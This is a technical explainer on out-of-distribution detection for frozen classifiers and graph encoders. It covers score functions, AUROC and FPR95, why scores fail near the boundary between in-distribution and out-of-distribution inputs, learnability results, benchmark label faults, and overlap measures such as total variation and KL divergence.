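# Out-of-distribution scores near the boundary: why a pre-trained model gets them wrong, and how to recalibrate them with test-time samples

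## What an out-of-distribution score is and where its boundary lies

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine learning model comes from the distribution that produced the model's training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. An ordinary classifier cannot make this decision by itself. Its probabilities over the training categories always sum to one, so it assigns every input, even an OOD one, to one of those categories, often with high confidence.

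In insect monitoring, for example, a camera in a forest photographs the insects that land in front of it, and a classifier trained on a fixed list of species names each one. Eventually a species arrives that is not on the list. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, point out that such an insect need not look strange. It may share its wing shape, texture and colours with one known species, and the classifier then confidently gives it that species' name, which the detector is meant to withhold.

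Several neighbouring fields work on much the same problem as OOD detection. Open-set recognition usually tests a model on categories held out from its own dataset, while OOD detection usually tests it on other datasets. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test and found that methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that anomaly detection differs a little more, because its training data may contain abnormal samples.

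### From photograph to decision

Most detectors sit on top of a frozen model, meaning one whose training is over and whose weights no longer change. The photograph x first passes through an encoder φ, which turns it into a feature vector φ(x), typically a few hundred numbers long. A last linear layer converts the features into one raw number per known class, the logit fᵢ(x). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

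pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

A scoring function takes the features, the logits or the probabilities and returns a number S(x), the OOD score. If S(x) is above a threshold τ, the detector rejects the photograph as unknown. Otherwise it accepts it and keeps the classifier's species name, which may still be wrong. A classifier that Tan and colleagues trained only on the known species correctly named 93.7% of test photographs of those species, and OOD detectors do not correct the misnamed ones.

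Practitioners usually choose τ without OOD data. They score some ID inputs and set τ so that a large share of them, commonly 95%, is accepted.

### Four initial scores

The initial score is the score computed from the frozen model alone, before any inputs seen after deployment have influenced it. Its sign varies between papers, and many define it so that a high value means ID. The four formulas below reverse the sign where necessary so that a higher score always means more OOD-like.

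The oldest and simplest of them is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It takes the probability of the winning class and negates it:

S(x) = −maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

Softmax has a weakness here. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the score is blind to the overall size of the logits, and that size carries information. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep it by using the energy:

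E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

T is a temperature, which can be set to 1. Ordinary classifier training pushes the energy of ID data down, so a high energy suggests OOD and the formula needs no change of sign. Liu and colleagues compare an ID photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with a picture of a house number from a different dataset. Their maximum softmax probabilities are nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, while their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. The probabilities are close because, at T = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. ID inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, and these differences mostly cancel in the sum.

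Energy is also flawed, because some classes receive larger logits than others whatever the input, and this offset affects the score. *TriScore* (2026) therefore subtracts the average ID logits before computing the energy.

Distance-based scores skip the logits and work with the features. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length one, z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, and measure how far the input lies from its k-th nearest training example z₍ₖ₎:

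S(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. With k that large, one stray training image near the input cannot lower the score by itself. For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so ranking by distance or by cosine gives the same order. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to replace the distance with a cosine and reports a threefold speed-up.

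All of this assumes an encoder for images and, for the logit-based scores, class labels. Graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, often come without labels. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD-D*, use the training loss itself as the score. Their method describes each graph G twice, once through the features of its nodes and once through its structure (how many neighbours each node has, and how likely a random walk is to return to it). Two encoders learn to give the two descriptions of one graph similar vectors, z and z′, and to keep those of different graphs apart. At the level of whole graphs, the loss in one direction is

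ℓ(G) = −log [ exp(sim(z_G, z′_G)/T) / Σ_H exp(sim(z_G, z′_H)/T) ]

where sim is cosine similarity and H runs over the other graphs in the batch. The loss averages this with the same expression in the other direction. For a graph of a familiar kind the two descriptions agree and the loss is small, while an unfamiliar graph produces a large one. Since the denominator contains the rest of the batch, the score also depends somewhat on which graphs happen to arrive together.

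*GOOD-D* adds a similar loss for individual nodes and one for clusters of graphs. The full version rescales each loss by its mean and spread on the training data before summing them, and also balances the losses during training. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the loss of a pre-trained graph encoder as the initial score, which its method, BaCa, then corrects.

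The four scores are on different scales, so an energy of −7 cannot be compared directly with a distance of 0.7. Only the order of inputs within each score matters for what follows.

### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a detector has scored ten photographs, six of known species and four of unknown ones.

| Group | Scores, from low to high |
|---|---|
| Known species (ID) | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 |
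| Unknown species (OOD) | 0.45, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input. The six ID and four OOD photographs form 24 pairs. The OOD photograph at 0.45 outscores four of the ID photographs, the one at 0.60 outscores five, and the two at 0.80 and 0.90 outscore all six. The OOD photograph therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%. Random guessing gives 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also observe that negating all the scores and swapping the roles of the two groups does not change the AUROC, so a paper's AUROC figures still hold after its scores are converted to the opposite sign convention.

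FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Accepting five of the six ID photographs would give only 83%, so the threshold must accept all six, which puts it at 0.70. Two of the four OOD photographs score below that, at 0.45 and 0.60, so the detector accepts them too and FPR95 is 50%.

AUROC averages over all the pairs, whereas FPR95 depends on the few ID inputs with the highest scores. Lowering the ID photograph's score from 0.70 to 0.55 raises AUROC only from 87.5% to 91.7%, but cuts FPR95 from 50% to 25%. The two metrics can also rank scores differently. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and house numbers as the OOD data, Liu and colleagues found that replacing softmax with energy cut FPR95 from 48.49% to 35.59% but also lowered AUROC slightly, from 91.89% to 90.96%.

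### Boundaries between classes, in meaning and in score

Researchers use the word "boundary" for several things that need not coincide.

A class boundary runs between two known classes. For example, a worn moth may be hard to classify because it could belong to either of two species on the list, but it is a known species either way. If a classifier that knows three species gives this moth the logits 10, 10 and 0, its maximum softmax probability is 0.50, which makes it look rather OOD. Its energy is −10.69, slightly lower than the −10.00 of an unambiguous moth with logits 10, 0 and 0, so by energy it is safely ID.

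A semantic boundary separates the categories the model learned from all others. Wang and colleagues call the appearance of new categories semantic shift. They distinguish it from covariate shift, in which the categories stay the same but the inputs look different, as when a known kind of moth is photographed with a different camera. OOD detection in image classification mostly concerns semantic shift, although common benchmarks mix the two.

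Benchmark designers use this distance in meaning to divide OOD data into near-OOD, which resembles the ID data, and far-OOD, which clearly differs from it. The OpenOOD benchmark, as Yang and colleagues describe it, tests a CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD data, and on handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD data. People judge which datasets are near or far without looking at any model's scores.

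The boundary that matters most for recalibration is the ID/OOD boundary, the range of scores where the upper tail of the ID scores meets the lower tail of the OOD scores, so that ID and OOD inputs receive similar scores. In the table of ten photographs, it runs from 0.45 to 0.70 and contains two ID and two OOD photographs. A different scoring function would put different photographs in that range.

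Inputs further in meaning from the training data often have scores further from those of the training data. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, the classifier trained on known moth species alone reached an AUROC of 92.9% against unknown species from the same region, 94.7% against species from elsewhere and 96.7% against insects that are not moths. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an exception with a classifier trained on handwritten digits. Its average confidence was 91% on pure random noise, which is about as far from a digit as an image can be. Handwritten characters from other alphabets are much closer in meaning to digits, but the classifier's average confidence on them was lower, at 86%, and they were easier to detect, with an AUROC of 96% against 90% for the noise.

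Which inputs count as close also depends on the score. On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC for energy of 80.91% on near-OOD data and 79.77% on far-OOD data, so the far-OOD data, which should be easier to detect, was if anything slightly harder. Nearest-neighbour distance on the same classifier gave the expected order, with 80.18% on near-OOD data and 82.40% on far-OOD data. Salehi and colleagues also note that a sample may differ little from the others in pixel space but a great deal in the space of learned features. A benchmark's near-OOD label is therefore only a rough guide to which inputs lie at a given detector's ID/OOD boundary.

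### What recalibration means

In machine learning, calibration usually concerns probabilities. For example, if a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Score recalibration instead changes the OOD scores to reduce the overlap between ID and OOD inputs. Hou and colleagues use "calibration" in this sense.

A score can be a poor probability and still separate inputs well. A confidence of 91% on random noise is far too high, yet the same softmax score separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because the digits generally scored even higher. Applying a strictly increasing function to a score may make it match observed frequencies, but it does not improve detection, because the order stays the same. Squaring every number in the table of ten photographs, for example, leaves the AUROC at 87.5% and FPR95 at 50%. Recalibration has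 to change the order. It must raise the unknown moth at 0.45 above the known one at 0.50, which requires information about the inputs that the initial score does not contain.

### The test-time setting

Recalibration methods look for that information in the inputs that arrive after deployment. In this setting, as Hou and colleagues define it for graphs, an encoder is first trained on ID data only. Test inputs then arrive in batches, some ID and some OOD, without labels showing which are which. The detector must score each input and may keep data from earlier batches, usually feature vectors in a store that papers call a memory, dictionary, bank or cache.

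If twenty photographs of a moth species missing from the training data turn up in one week, each may look like a poor picture of a known species, but together they form a new cluster. Yang and colleagues have a similar medical case in mind, in which doctors early in an epidemic need to gather the features of a disease that no training set contains.

The model's weights stay fixed, or nearly so. *OODD* changes no weights and only compares new features with stored ones. BaCa keeps the encoder fixed but, as test data comes in, trains a small attention module that weighs the stored features. Other methods update the classifier itself on each batch, which Yang and colleagues warn can make detection unstable and damage the classification of ID inputs.

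A detector that recalibrates its scores using a memory of test samples can score the same photograph differently as the memory changes, even with every weight frozen, whereas the photograph's nearest-neighbour score stays fixed. The detector fills this memory using its own unverified predictions of which inputs are ID and which are OOD.

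## Why the initial score is weakest near the boundary

The initial score determines which test inputs enter the memory, so its mistakes carry over into recalibration. Yang and colleagues measured how energy and nearest-neighbour distance perform without correction. Two of the ID datasets in the table come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-1K has a thousand categories, and ImageNet-200 has two hundred of those. All figures are percentages.

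| ID dataset and score | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | FPR95, near-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 61.34 | 41.69 |
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbour | 90.64 | 92.96 | 34.01 | 24.27 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 80.91 | 79.77 | 55.62 | 56.59 |
| CIFAR-100, nearest neighbour | 80.18 | 82.40 | 61.22 | 53.65 |
| ImageNet-200, energy | 82.50 | 90.86 | 60.24 | 34.86 |
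| ImageNet-200, nearest neighbour | 81.57 | 93.16 | 60.18 | 27.27 |
| ImageNet-1K, energy | 75.89 | 89.47 | 68.56 | 38.39 |

Near-OOD data is usually harder to detect than far-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, the FPR95 of energy is 69% for near-OOD data and 38% for far-OOD data. The exception, mentioned earlier, is CIFAR-100, where energy does slightly worse on far-OOD data. Two other logit-based scores in the same experiments show this reversal, but the three scores that use features all do better on far-OOD data, so the reversal seems to come from the logits and not from the images.

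Errors cluster at the ID/OOD boundary partly by definition. Three causes explain why so many inputs score near it, and a fourth makes the threshold unstable.

### Training ignores everything outside the training data

A classifier's training loss is a sum over ID examples, so each training step adjusts the weights to improve the logits of known moths. Because the loss includes no other insects, the features and logits of an unknown moth depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. Hou and colleagues give this as the reason the scores of pre-trained graph encoders are unreliable, especially near the boundary.

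The extrapolation can go badly wrong even on trivial inputs. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested detectors on synthetic images that any detector ought to reject, such as plain black ones. One of their scores was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class mean μ_c, relative to the spread Σ of the ID features:

S(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

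This score rejected every black, white and grey image when used with a vision transformer (ViT), but accepted all of them as ID when used with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Both networks were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, before learning the thousand ID classes, so the larger training set did not prevent the failure.

Training the same network several times with different random seeds can reveal this cause. If ID accuracy is similar across runs but OOD error varies, the scores outside the training data depend partly on the seed. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, ID accuracy varied by ±0.30 points over three runs, while the near-OOD FPR95 of energy varied by ±4.63.

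Outlier exposure tries to fix this by adding auxiliary outliers to the training set and training the classifier to give every class equal probability on them. It works well on small benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues found that it struggles at the scale of ImageNet. They attribute much of its earlier success to auxiliary data that lay close, in feature space, to the OOD test data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that outlier exposure improved detection on most of its benchmarks with new categories, but lowered the classifier's accuracy on known categories under covariate shift by more than 10%.

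Another proposed remedy is to measure the model's uncertainty about its own weights, for example by training several networks and checking where they disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as the model is trained on more ID data, whether or not OOD inputs exist. When Li and colleagues enlarged the training set of a small Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, its OOD detection got worse.

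### Unknown inputs with familiar features

A network learns features that separate its training classes and may ignore all other differences. Li and colleagues trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Dogs share the traits that separate cats from trucks, such as fur or ears, and the features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Energy and softmax scores cannot recover the difference either, because the logits are computed from the same features.

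The same thing happens in large networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a test set of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes that do not occur in ImageNet-1K. Their best detector on average, a ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which the networks often confuse with sea lions. It also accepted 91% of cat-faced spiders (confused with barn spiders) and 84% of donuts (confused with bagels). Most people can tell a donut from a bagel, and a ViT classifier for ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, named 92% of the seal photographs correctly. The difference was visible in the images, but the detector's features did not represent it strongly enough.

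In graphs, the shared structure is topology. An encoder trained on one collection of molecules may map molecules from another collection to similar vectors if the bonds in both form similar patterns. Hou and colleagues name this as a source of overlapping scores.

Training a model to cluster each class more tightly may worsen OOD detection. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, added a loss that pulls each class towards its centre. Classification accuracy rose, but the average OOD AUROC fell from 94.83% to 93.66%. The drop is small and comes from a single ID dataset, CIFAR-10, so it is weak evidence.

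When this is the cause, the wrongly accepted OOD inputs are concentrated in a few known classes, and their distances to the training examples of those classes look ordinary. Sorting these inputs by predicted class is usually enough to show the pattern, but it requires some OOD inputs whose labels a person has checked.

### Known inputs that are hard or rare

Difficult ID inputs also contribute to the overlap, and the kind of difficulty that matters depends on the score. Energy rises when the evidence is weak. If blur lowers a known moth's logits from 10, 0 and 0 to 4, 0 and 0, its maximum softmax probability is still 0.96, but its energy rises from −10.00 to −4.04. An unknown moth with the same logits would get the same score. Maximum softmax probability falls when known classes are tied, as it did with the worn moth.

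Ties are common in ImageNet-1K because many of its photographs show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out these photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a hand-curated test set for ImageNet-1K models. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet-1K. Logit-based scores separated the multi-class photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%, although all the multi-class photographs were ID.

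Ties between classes become more common as the number of classes grows. A classifier trained on many similar species may spread its probability over several of them, which makes an ordinary ID photograph look OOD. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) also found that probability-based scores were best at catching misclassified ID inputs, while scores that use the geometry of the features did better on strongly shifted OOD inputs with convolutional networks. A score can therefore be good at measuring how hard an input is to classify but mediocre at measuring whether it is OOD.

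Rare classes are a particular problem for nearest-neighbour distance. Suppose a known species has only 20 training photographs and the detector uses k = 50, as Sun and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. At least 30 of the 50 nearest neighbours of any new photograph of that species must belong to other species. The distance to the fiftieth neighbour is therefore at least the distance to the nearest photograph of another species, however well the encoder recognises the rare one.

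The overall acceptance rate does not show this. If the species makes up 1% of the ID photographs, the detector could reject every photograph of the species and still accept 95% of all ID inputs. It therefore helps to compute the acceptance rate separately for each known class, and to check whether the highest-scoring ID inputs are mostly blurred, crowded or misclassified.

### A threshold that rests on few samples

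With 100 ID inputs and a 95% acceptance rate, only five inputs lie above the threshold τ, and a different draw of 100 would put τ somewhere else. For n inputs, the share of future ID inputs that the detector accepts has a standard error of roughly

√(0.95 × 0.05 / n)

which is 2.2 percentage points for n = 100, 0.7 for n = 1,000 and 0.2 for n = 10,000.

The effect on OOD inputs is often larger. Suppose ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is then τ = 1.645, and 36% of OOD inputs fall below it. This threshold is in the tail of the ID distribution but near the peak of the OOD distribution, where the OOD density is 3.6 times the ID density. A small shift of τ therefore changes the share of accepted OOD inputs 3.6 times as much as the share of accepted ID inputs. If τ is estimated from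 100 ID inputs, FPR95 is uncertain by about eight percentage points. With 10,000 inputs, the uncertainty falls to a little under one point.

Resampling the ID inputs with replacement and recomputing τ each time can show whether a detector has this problem. If FPR95 varies widely while AUROC barely changes, the tail has too few samples. The variation of ±4.63 points in the CIFAR-10 runs probably comes mostly from differences between the networks, because CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, enough to keep sampling error small.

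### What better scoring could remove

Li and colleagues use the same two normal distributions, now for the inputs themselves. Each input is a single number x, with ID inputs centred on 0 and OOD inputs on 2. A perfect density model of the ID data would rank inputs by how improbable they are, which here means by their distance from 0. It would give x = −2 and x = 2 the same score, although OOD inputs are far more common near 2 than near −2. This ranking has an AUROC of 85.5%.

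The best possible ranking uses the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density. Here that ratio increases steadily with x, so ranking by x is also optimal and gives an AUROC of 92.1%. The difference of 6.6 points is error that can be removed, but only with knowledge of where the OOD inputs lie. The remaining 7.9 points can't be removed. At x = 1, for example, the two densities are equal, so there is no way to tell from the input which distribution it came from.

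For real networks, Li and colleagues estimated the two parts by training a linear classifier on the features of labelled ID and OOD images. This classifier is an oracle, because no real detector has these labels, and they treated its errors as irreducible. They then restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions that best separated a given OOD dataset from the ID data. This raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the two ViTs tested.

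Much of the distance score's error was therefore removable, since the features held the information but the score gave it too little weight. But the right weights depend on the OOD data. For one of the ViTs, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and plant photographs. Adding a feature-based score to a logit-based one did not reliably help either.

Here "irreducible" is relative to the oracle and the encoder. The oracle was linear, so a more flexible classifier might find differences that it missed. Another encoder may also separate inputs that this one confuses, as the fur seals show. But a recalibration method that keeps the encoder frozen cannot recover information the encoder has discarded. The confusion would remain under every encoder only if the inputs themselves overlapped.

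### Is OOD detection learnable?

The best-known theoretical result on this question comes from Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They consider a set of domains, each of which mixes an ID distribution with an OOD distribution in unknown proportions. A rule h gives every input either a known class or the label "OOD", and its risk R_D(h) is its expected loss on domain D. Detection is learnable for a family H of rules if a single algorithm A satisfies, for every domain in the set,

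E_S[ R_D(A(S)) − inf_{h∈H} R_D(h) ] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n → ∞

where S is a sample of n labelled ID examples. The definition does not demand zero error. It demands that the algorithm approach the best rule in H as its training data grows.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the ID and OOD inputs of some domain overlap and H contains rules that are perfect on each group taken alone. Suppose that 10% of known moths look exactly like 10% of unknown ones, and all other moths are easy to tell apart. Let α be the share of unknown moths in the test data. Accepting the look-alikes as known gives an error rate of 0.1α, and rejecting them gives 0.1(1 − α). The best rule accepts them if α < 0.5 and rejects them otherwise, so the lowest possible risk is 0.1 · min(α, 1 − α).

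The algorithm cannot adapt in this way, because it trains only on known moths, which contain no information about α. It must use one rule for every α. That rule's risk is a straight line in α, while the lowest possible risk rises to 0.05 and falls again. At one end of the range or the other, the algorithm's risk will therefore exceed the optimum by about 0.05 or more, no matter how many known moths it trains on.

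Detection can be unlearnable even when the distributions don't overlap. According to a second theorem, this happens when the family of rules has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), can reject any given point, and contains rules that accept unlimited numbers of points. For fully connected neural networks, detection on separated domains is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible CIFAR-sized images, so the guarantee has little practical value.

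*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on the share of OOD inputs. In the one-dimensional example, the OOD inputs might centre on either 2 or −2. The best ranking is by x in the first case and by −x in the second, and each reaches an AUROC of 92.1%. The ID data is the same in both cases, so an algorithm that uses only the ID data must give the same ranking in both. No single ranking averages more than 85.5% over the two cases.

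These theorems still allow detection to succeed under certain restrictions. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the ID data (the far-OOD case), and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, though detection can still fail even when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap.

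The theorems apply to algorithms that learn only from ID data. A test-time method also uses unlabelled test inputs, which in the one-dimensional example would show whether the second group lies on the right or the left. Those inputs would not help with an input at x = 1.

### Mislabelled test images

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the benchmark, because some images labeled OOD contain ID objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K. They found objects from the thousand ID classes in 59.5% of the images from Places (scenes), 57.0% from Species (animals, plants and fungi), 41.6% from SSB-hard, 25.6% from Textures, 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from iNaturalist (plant photographs).

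Some images labelled OOD contain ID objects. Sometimes the whole category belongs to an ID class, as when Places supplies hayfields as OOD images although "hay" is an ImageNet-1K class. In other cases the category is OOD but an ID object also appears in the picture, such as a plate next to a table knife. Other images are ambiguous. The ImageNet-1K class for orangutans lists both the common name and the Latin name of the Bornean species, so a Sumatran orangutan fits the common name but not the Latin one. Bitterwolf and colleagues left such cases out of NINCO.

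These faults penalise good detectors. In one photograph, a flying fox (OOD) hangs in front of some oranges (an ID class). The ViT recognised the oranges with high confidence, and the benchmark counted that as an error. An older network predicted "squirrel monkey", but its low confidence counted as a correct rejection. Removing the faulty images from the Species sample lowered FPR95 by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6 points for softmax.

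In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the near-OOD group for ImageNet consists of SSB-hard and NINCO. A detector that made no mistakes and scored the mislabelled images like any other ID image would still have an FPR95 of about 40% and an AUROC of about 79% on SSB-hard. Its AUROC would be about 90% for the near-OOD group, if the two datasets count equally, and about 94% for the far-OOD group (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). If the test sets contain faults at the rates found in the inspection, faulty labels could therefore account for roughly five of the 13.6 points between near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC for energy on ImageNet-1K.

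Faulty labels also weaken some of the evidence against the scores. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores did no better than chance on the "striped" category of Textures, which they present as a case of OOD images with low uncertainty. But according to Bitterwolf and colleagues, images in that category often show zebra stripes, and zebra is an ImageNet-1K class.

The grouping into near and far is open to question. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted OOD datasets by their distance from the ID data in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the house numbers were in a middle group and the scenes and textures were far, whereas OpenOOD classifies all three as far.

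### Larger pre-trained models

Larger models narrow the gap slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve models of different sizes on ImageNet-OOD. The largest, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, was trained on a very large collection of internet images, but even with its features, the oracle fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC. The best of six practical scores stayed below the oracle for every model, and much of the shortfall came from feature directions that were irrelevant to the task.

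A model's training data matters as well as its size. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved detection on NINCO, especially for scores that use features. In the same tests, some models trained with CLIP or on other very large datasets classified more accurately but were surprisingly poor at detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise conclude that the learned features largely determine how well detection works, and they found that the best scores for convolutional networks differed from the best scores for ViTs. Anyone who replaces the encoder should therefore compare the scores again.

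### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think none of these repairs fixes the underlying problem. A distance score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and a logit-based score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose. Neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution. They argue that a model trained only to distinguish known classes cannot reliably estimate that probability, and that changing the scoring formula will not fix this.

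In one of the paper's examples, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was right 96.3% of the time on in-distribution (ID) inputs. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, uncertainty-based scores also accepted more than 92% of question-sentence pairs from a different task, so they barely distinguished the two.

The critique is right about what the scores measure, but it is weaker evidence against their usefulness. An indirect measure can still work well when inputs from unknown classes are also far from the training data. With ImageNet-200, for example, nearest-neighbour distance reaches an AUROC of 93.16% on far-OOD data. Such measures work least well near the boundary, where an unknown moth may be closer to the training data than a known one.

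The most natural remedy is to add an extra class for everything unknown. In one experiment, a network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra class worked only when the OOD examples in training resembled those in the test. Such examples may not be available before deployment, but a memory of test inputs can supply them if enough of its pseudo-labels are correct.

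## Measuring how much the two groups of scores overlap

Recalibration is meant to make ID and OOD scores overlap less, so judging it requires measuring that overlap. AUROC and FPR95 are two ways to do this. Many papers also use the KL divergence, and Hou and colleagues plot it over the course of testing to show the two groups of scores moving apart. But the KL divergence can rise steeply while almost nothing changes at the ID/OOD boundary.

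### Definitions

Let p(s) be the density of the ID scores and q(s) the density of the OOD scores. The total variation distance is half the area between the two curves:

TV = ½ ∫ |p(s) − q(s)| ds

It is also the largest difference, over all possible sets of scores, between the share of ID inputs and the share of OOD inputs that fall in the set. The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both curves:

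OVL = ∫ min(p(s), q(s)) ds = 1 − TV

Each curve encloses an area of 1, so the total variation distance between them is 1 minus the area they share. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives a short derivation. An overlap of 100% means the score carries no information about which group an input belongs to.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio. It has two directions, depending on which group supplies the average:

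KL(OOD‖ID) = ∫ q(s) log [q(s)/p(s)] ds

KL(ID‖OOD) = ∫ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)] ds

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. KL(OOD‖ID) is large when some OOD inputs receive scores that ID inputs almost never receive, and KL(ID‖OOD) is large in the reverse case. Neither has an upper limit. If 1% of OOD scores fall where the ID density is zero, KL(OOD‖ID) is infinite, even if the other 99% are indistinguishable from ID scores.

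The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each density with their average, m(s) = (p(s) + q(s))/2:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

It is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

### The lowest possible error

Total variation has a direct meaning for detection. Suppose a detector accepts every input whose score lies in some set A. Its balanced error is the average of the share of ID inputs it rejects and the share of OOD inputs it accepts. Writing P(A) and Q(A) for the shares of ID and OOD inputs that it accepts,

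balanced error = ½ [(1 − P(A)) + Q(A)] = ½ [1 − (P(A) − Q(A))]

The difference P(A) − Q(A) can't exceed TV, and it equals TV when A contains exactly the scores at which ID inputs are denser than OOD inputs. The lowest possible balanced error is therefore

½ (1 − TV) = ½ OVL

An overlap of 32% thus means that no rule based on this score can have a balanced error below 16%.

A single threshold reaches this minimum if the ratio q(s)/p(s) rises steadily with the score. Otherwise the best rule may need several thresholds, for example to reject both very low and very high scores. The lowest balanced error for a single threshold is ½ (1 − D), where D is the largest amount, over all thresholds, by which the share of ID scores at or below the threshold exceeds the share of OOD scores at or below it.

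### Two normal distributions

Let the ID scores follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD scores N(d,1). The logarithm of the density ratio at score s is then ds − d²/2. OOD scores average d, so KL(OOD‖ID) is d² − d²/2 = d²/2, and by symmetry the other direction is the same. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the other measures are

OVL = 2Φ(−d/2), AUROC = Φ(d/√2), FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − d)

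| | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, either direction (nats) | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| Jensen-Shannon (nats) | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Overlap | 61.7% | 31.7% | 13.4% |
| Lowest balanced error | 30.9% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| AUROC | 76.0% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| FPR95 | 74.0% | 36.1% | 8.8% |

The previous section used the case d = 2, where the usual threshold of 1.645 accepts 36.1% of OOD inputs. Since it also rejects 5% of ID inputs, its balanced error is 20.6%, well above the minimum. Moving the threshold to 1 would make both errors 15.9%, but it would also reject about three times as many ID inputs.

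In this example all the measures improve together, because one number, d, controls everything. Real scores are rarely so tidy.

### What a KL value guarantees

Pinsker's inequality links KL to total variation:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Pinsker's inequality holds for both directions of KL. At d = 1 it limits TV to 0.50, so the overlap must be at least 50%; the true overlap is 61.7%. At d = 2, KL reaches 2 nats and the limit on TV rises to 1. TV can never exceed 1, so from that point on the inequality gives no information about the overlap.

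Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends the less well-known Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which never becomes vacuous:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

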